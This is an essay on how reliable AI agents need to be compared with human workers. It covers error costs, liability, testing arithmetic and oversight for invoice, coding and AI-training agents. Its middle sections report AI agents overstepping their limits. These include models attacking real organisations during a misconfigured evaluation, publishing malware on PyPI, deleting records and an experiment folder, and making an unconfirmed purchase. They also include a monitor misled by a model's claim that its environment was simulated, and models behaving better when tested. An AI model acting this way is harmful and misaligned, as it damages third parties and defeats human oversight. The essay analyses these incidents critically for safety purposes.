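A clerk who pays invoices usually has a manager, a spending limit and a colleague who checks the larger payments. If the clerk gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the colleague catches 70% of these errors, three wrong payments in 10,000 still go out. An agent that replaces both of them has to make less than a third as many errors as the clerk to match that rate.

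This applies the same standard to two ways of doing the work, although it looks like a higher standard for the agent. It is probably the best general reason to expect more from an unsupervised agent than from an individual person, and it doesn't assume that machines differ from people in any other way.

The same comparison can justify using an agent that is worse than a person. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that researchers should judge the safety of a person and an agent working together, because an imperfect agent can still catch what the person overlooks. If a laboratory worker misses 30% of hazards and an agent independently misses 40%, both will miss only 12%. At the level of dependence that Swain and Guttmann call "high", both would miss 21%, which is still better than the worker alone. The benefit could disappear if the worker became less careful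 because the agent was there.

### Rarer errors can do more harm

An agent can make fewer errors than a person and still do more damage. Suppose a clerk makes ten wrong payments per 10,000 invoices, each costing $100, for a total of $1,000. An agent makes only one wrong payment per 10,000 invoices. Nine in ten of its errors also cost $100, but one in ten sends $200,000 to a fraudster. On average, the agent's errors cost about $20,000 per 10,000 invoices, about 20 times as much as the clerk's.

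If the company's bank refused any payment by the agent above $5,000, the largest loss would be $5,000, and the average cost would fall to about $590. This would make the agent safer than the clerk, even though its accuracy would not change.

Such a limit works only if the company can foresee the kind of error. Reed and colleagues think agents are less predictable than employees, because they reach decisions differently and may have a very different tolerance for risk. This is a problem for their own proposal, which is to ask what a sensible person would have done. That test can show afterwards that an agent acted badly, but it gives a company little help in predicting what the agent will do.

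Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and lost weeks of computation. It then finished the project, so the benchmark recorded a success. A person could have done the same, but would probably have asked first whose files they were.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating an agent's safety as a hard constraint, so that higher accuracy elsewhere can't make up for any decline in it. This seems right for errors like the deleted experiment, because finishing more projects would not bring back the lost data.

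### Who answers for the harm?

If an employee harms a customer, the customer can usually hold the employer responsible. Responsibility can be harder to assign when an agent causes the harm, because one company trains the model, another may adapt it, and a third deploys it. Reed and colleagues point out that the company deploying the model may not know about risks the others created. Porter (2021) considers who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw.

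Courts and regulators have not let organizations blame their software. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. Reed and colleagues give a more serious example from the Netherlands, where an automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the data protection authority rejected that argument.

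Masley says in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that people can watch a computer constantly and reprogram it at the first sign of misbehaviour, which they can't do to an employee. This helps prevent further errors but doesn't compensate anyone for earlier ones. Reed and colleagues note that a company may also prefer not to monitor carefully, because doing so produces evidence that it knew about a problem.

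A lower error rate would reduce the number of victims, but each of them would still have the same difficulty getting compensation. A rule on who has to pay would help them more. Abbott's proposal has some merit because suing a manufacturer over a faulty product can be difficult and expensive. A victim would have an easier case if they only had to show that a car drove worse than a careful person would.

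### Models that entered real systems

These arguments all treat harm as the result of errors, but in 2026 several of Anthropic's models caused harm in a different way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much more critical account of what the models had done.

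As an exercise, the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and they did. In seven runs, the models attacked real systems. Each of these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. To publish a malicious package on PyPI, the repository from which programmers install most Python software, it needed an account, which required an email address. It first tried to pay for a phone number to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

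Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake. That may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

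In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but stopped its attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

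Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing.

Low skill doesn't explain these incidents. Mythos 5 overcame one obstacle after another, which is what a worker needs to do to finish a long job. Better error correction would have made its attack more likely to succeed.

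Mythos 5 also behaved badly in a separate test, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected it to the internet. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When the maintainer warned it, the model replied that the warning wasn't fair.

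### Why an error rate doesn't measure aims

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found only the ones it already knew about. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, but this rate is weak evidence of safety because most of the transcripts came from situations that gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably overestimates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models said they thought the situation was fake in some way. They still show that a failure rate can depend almost entirely on how often a particular situation comes up.

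Suppose such a situation occurs once in a million tasks, and the agent causes serious harm in 82% of those cases. A company that tests the agent on 3,000 ordinary tasks has a 99.8% chance of seeing no harm. If it recreates the situation three times, it has a 99% chance of seeing harm at least once. To learn about an agent's aims, developers therefore need to test it in situations where bad aims would change what it does. Anthropic had never run a test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, and its tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

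More capable models could make such tests less informative. Anthropic warns that they may recognise when someone is testing them and behave better then.

An agent with misaligned aims can also defeat a checker if the checker accepts the agent's excuse for its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when it couldn't see that reasoning.

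Employees can have bad aims too, and employers guard against this with references, divided responsibilities, audits and the threat of punishment, not by counting errors. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, a company with 1,000 employees will have about one thief, but a company running 1,000 copies of a model that would steal will have 1,000. This is a good reason to demand more evidence about an agent's aims than about one employee's, however few errors the agent makes.

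### How many trials would prove a low failure rate?

A high standard means little if nobody can show that an agent meets it. Suppose a developer claims that its agent fails with probability p or less, and a customer tests it n times without a failure. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The customer can be 95% confident in the claim once this falls to 5%, which happens at about:

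n = 3/p

Somebody also has to check each result. The last column assumes that this takes ten minutes per trial.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 500,000 |

If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/p. Demonstrating the accuracy that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want for high-stakes work would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible for invoices, which an agent can process in seconds and software can partly check, but not for projects that take a week each.

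Trials of an agent must be independent and resemble its real work. Running the same 100 invoices 30 times gives much less information than running 3,000 different ones. A company that asks for a tenfold improvement must pay for ten times as much testing or rely on the developer's claim.

### Three jobs, three standards

The right standard depends on whether people can undo an error, who else might catch it, and how bad the worst outcome could be. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a useful scale of autonomy, on which a system only makes recommendations, acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement.

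An agent that drafts code for a programmer to approve can reasonably be worse at the job than a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call this a reliability "discount". The agent works on a copy of the program, so the programmer can delete a bad draft. If writing the code would take the programmer three hours, reviewing a draft takes 20 minutes, and half of the drafts are good enough to use, the agent saves an average of 70 minutes per task.

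How far the standard can be lowered depends on the quality of the review and on whether the agent's copy is really separate from the original. A single reviewer misses most of the errors in a piece of code, so software for a drug pump needs far more checking than software for a company newsletter. If the agent produces ten times as much code, reviewers may start approving it without reading it. Anthropic's incidents began because an environment that was supposed to be closed was actually open.

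An agent that pays invoices needs a stricter standard, because a bank can't always recover money once it has left the account. A company using one should compare it with a clerk and the colleague who checks the clerk's work, and count large losses separately from small ones. It could also hold each payment for a day so that a person can stop it, and limit what all copies of the agent can spend in a day. If that limit were $50,000, a fault that made every copy fail would cost at most that much before someone looked at the accounts.

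The bank, not the agent, must enforce these limits. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agent Operator once made a purchase without the required user confirmation. If the limits hold, human-level accuracy may be enough for small payments. Large ones should still need a person's approval, since the delay is trivial compared with the possible loss.

The third agent manages the training of new AI models. It chooses the training tasks, decides which behaviour to reward, and starts and stops training runs. A developer can go back to an earlier version of a model, but only after noticing that something is wrong. By then, thousands of customers may be using the faulty model, or the developer may be using it to train or monitor other models, so nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the damage.

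Testing can't establish a low enough error rate for this job. A developer that trained ten models a year would need 30 years without a failure to show that its agent spoiled fewer than one in 100. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* concludes from its model of risk that nothing can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly says that humanity doesn't need to get everything right about the arrival of powerful AI, but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from.

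Matching human performance would not be enough here either. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on some impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Employees found the other version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An agent that managed training as well as Anthropic's staff could have made the same decision.

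Any change to what a model is rewarded for or how it is monitored should therefore require human approval, however good the agent's record is. For now, this requirement probably slows developers little, because they still need people for some of the research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. The requirement will slow developers more as agents take over the rest of the work, because the agents will then have to wait for people to approve the changes.
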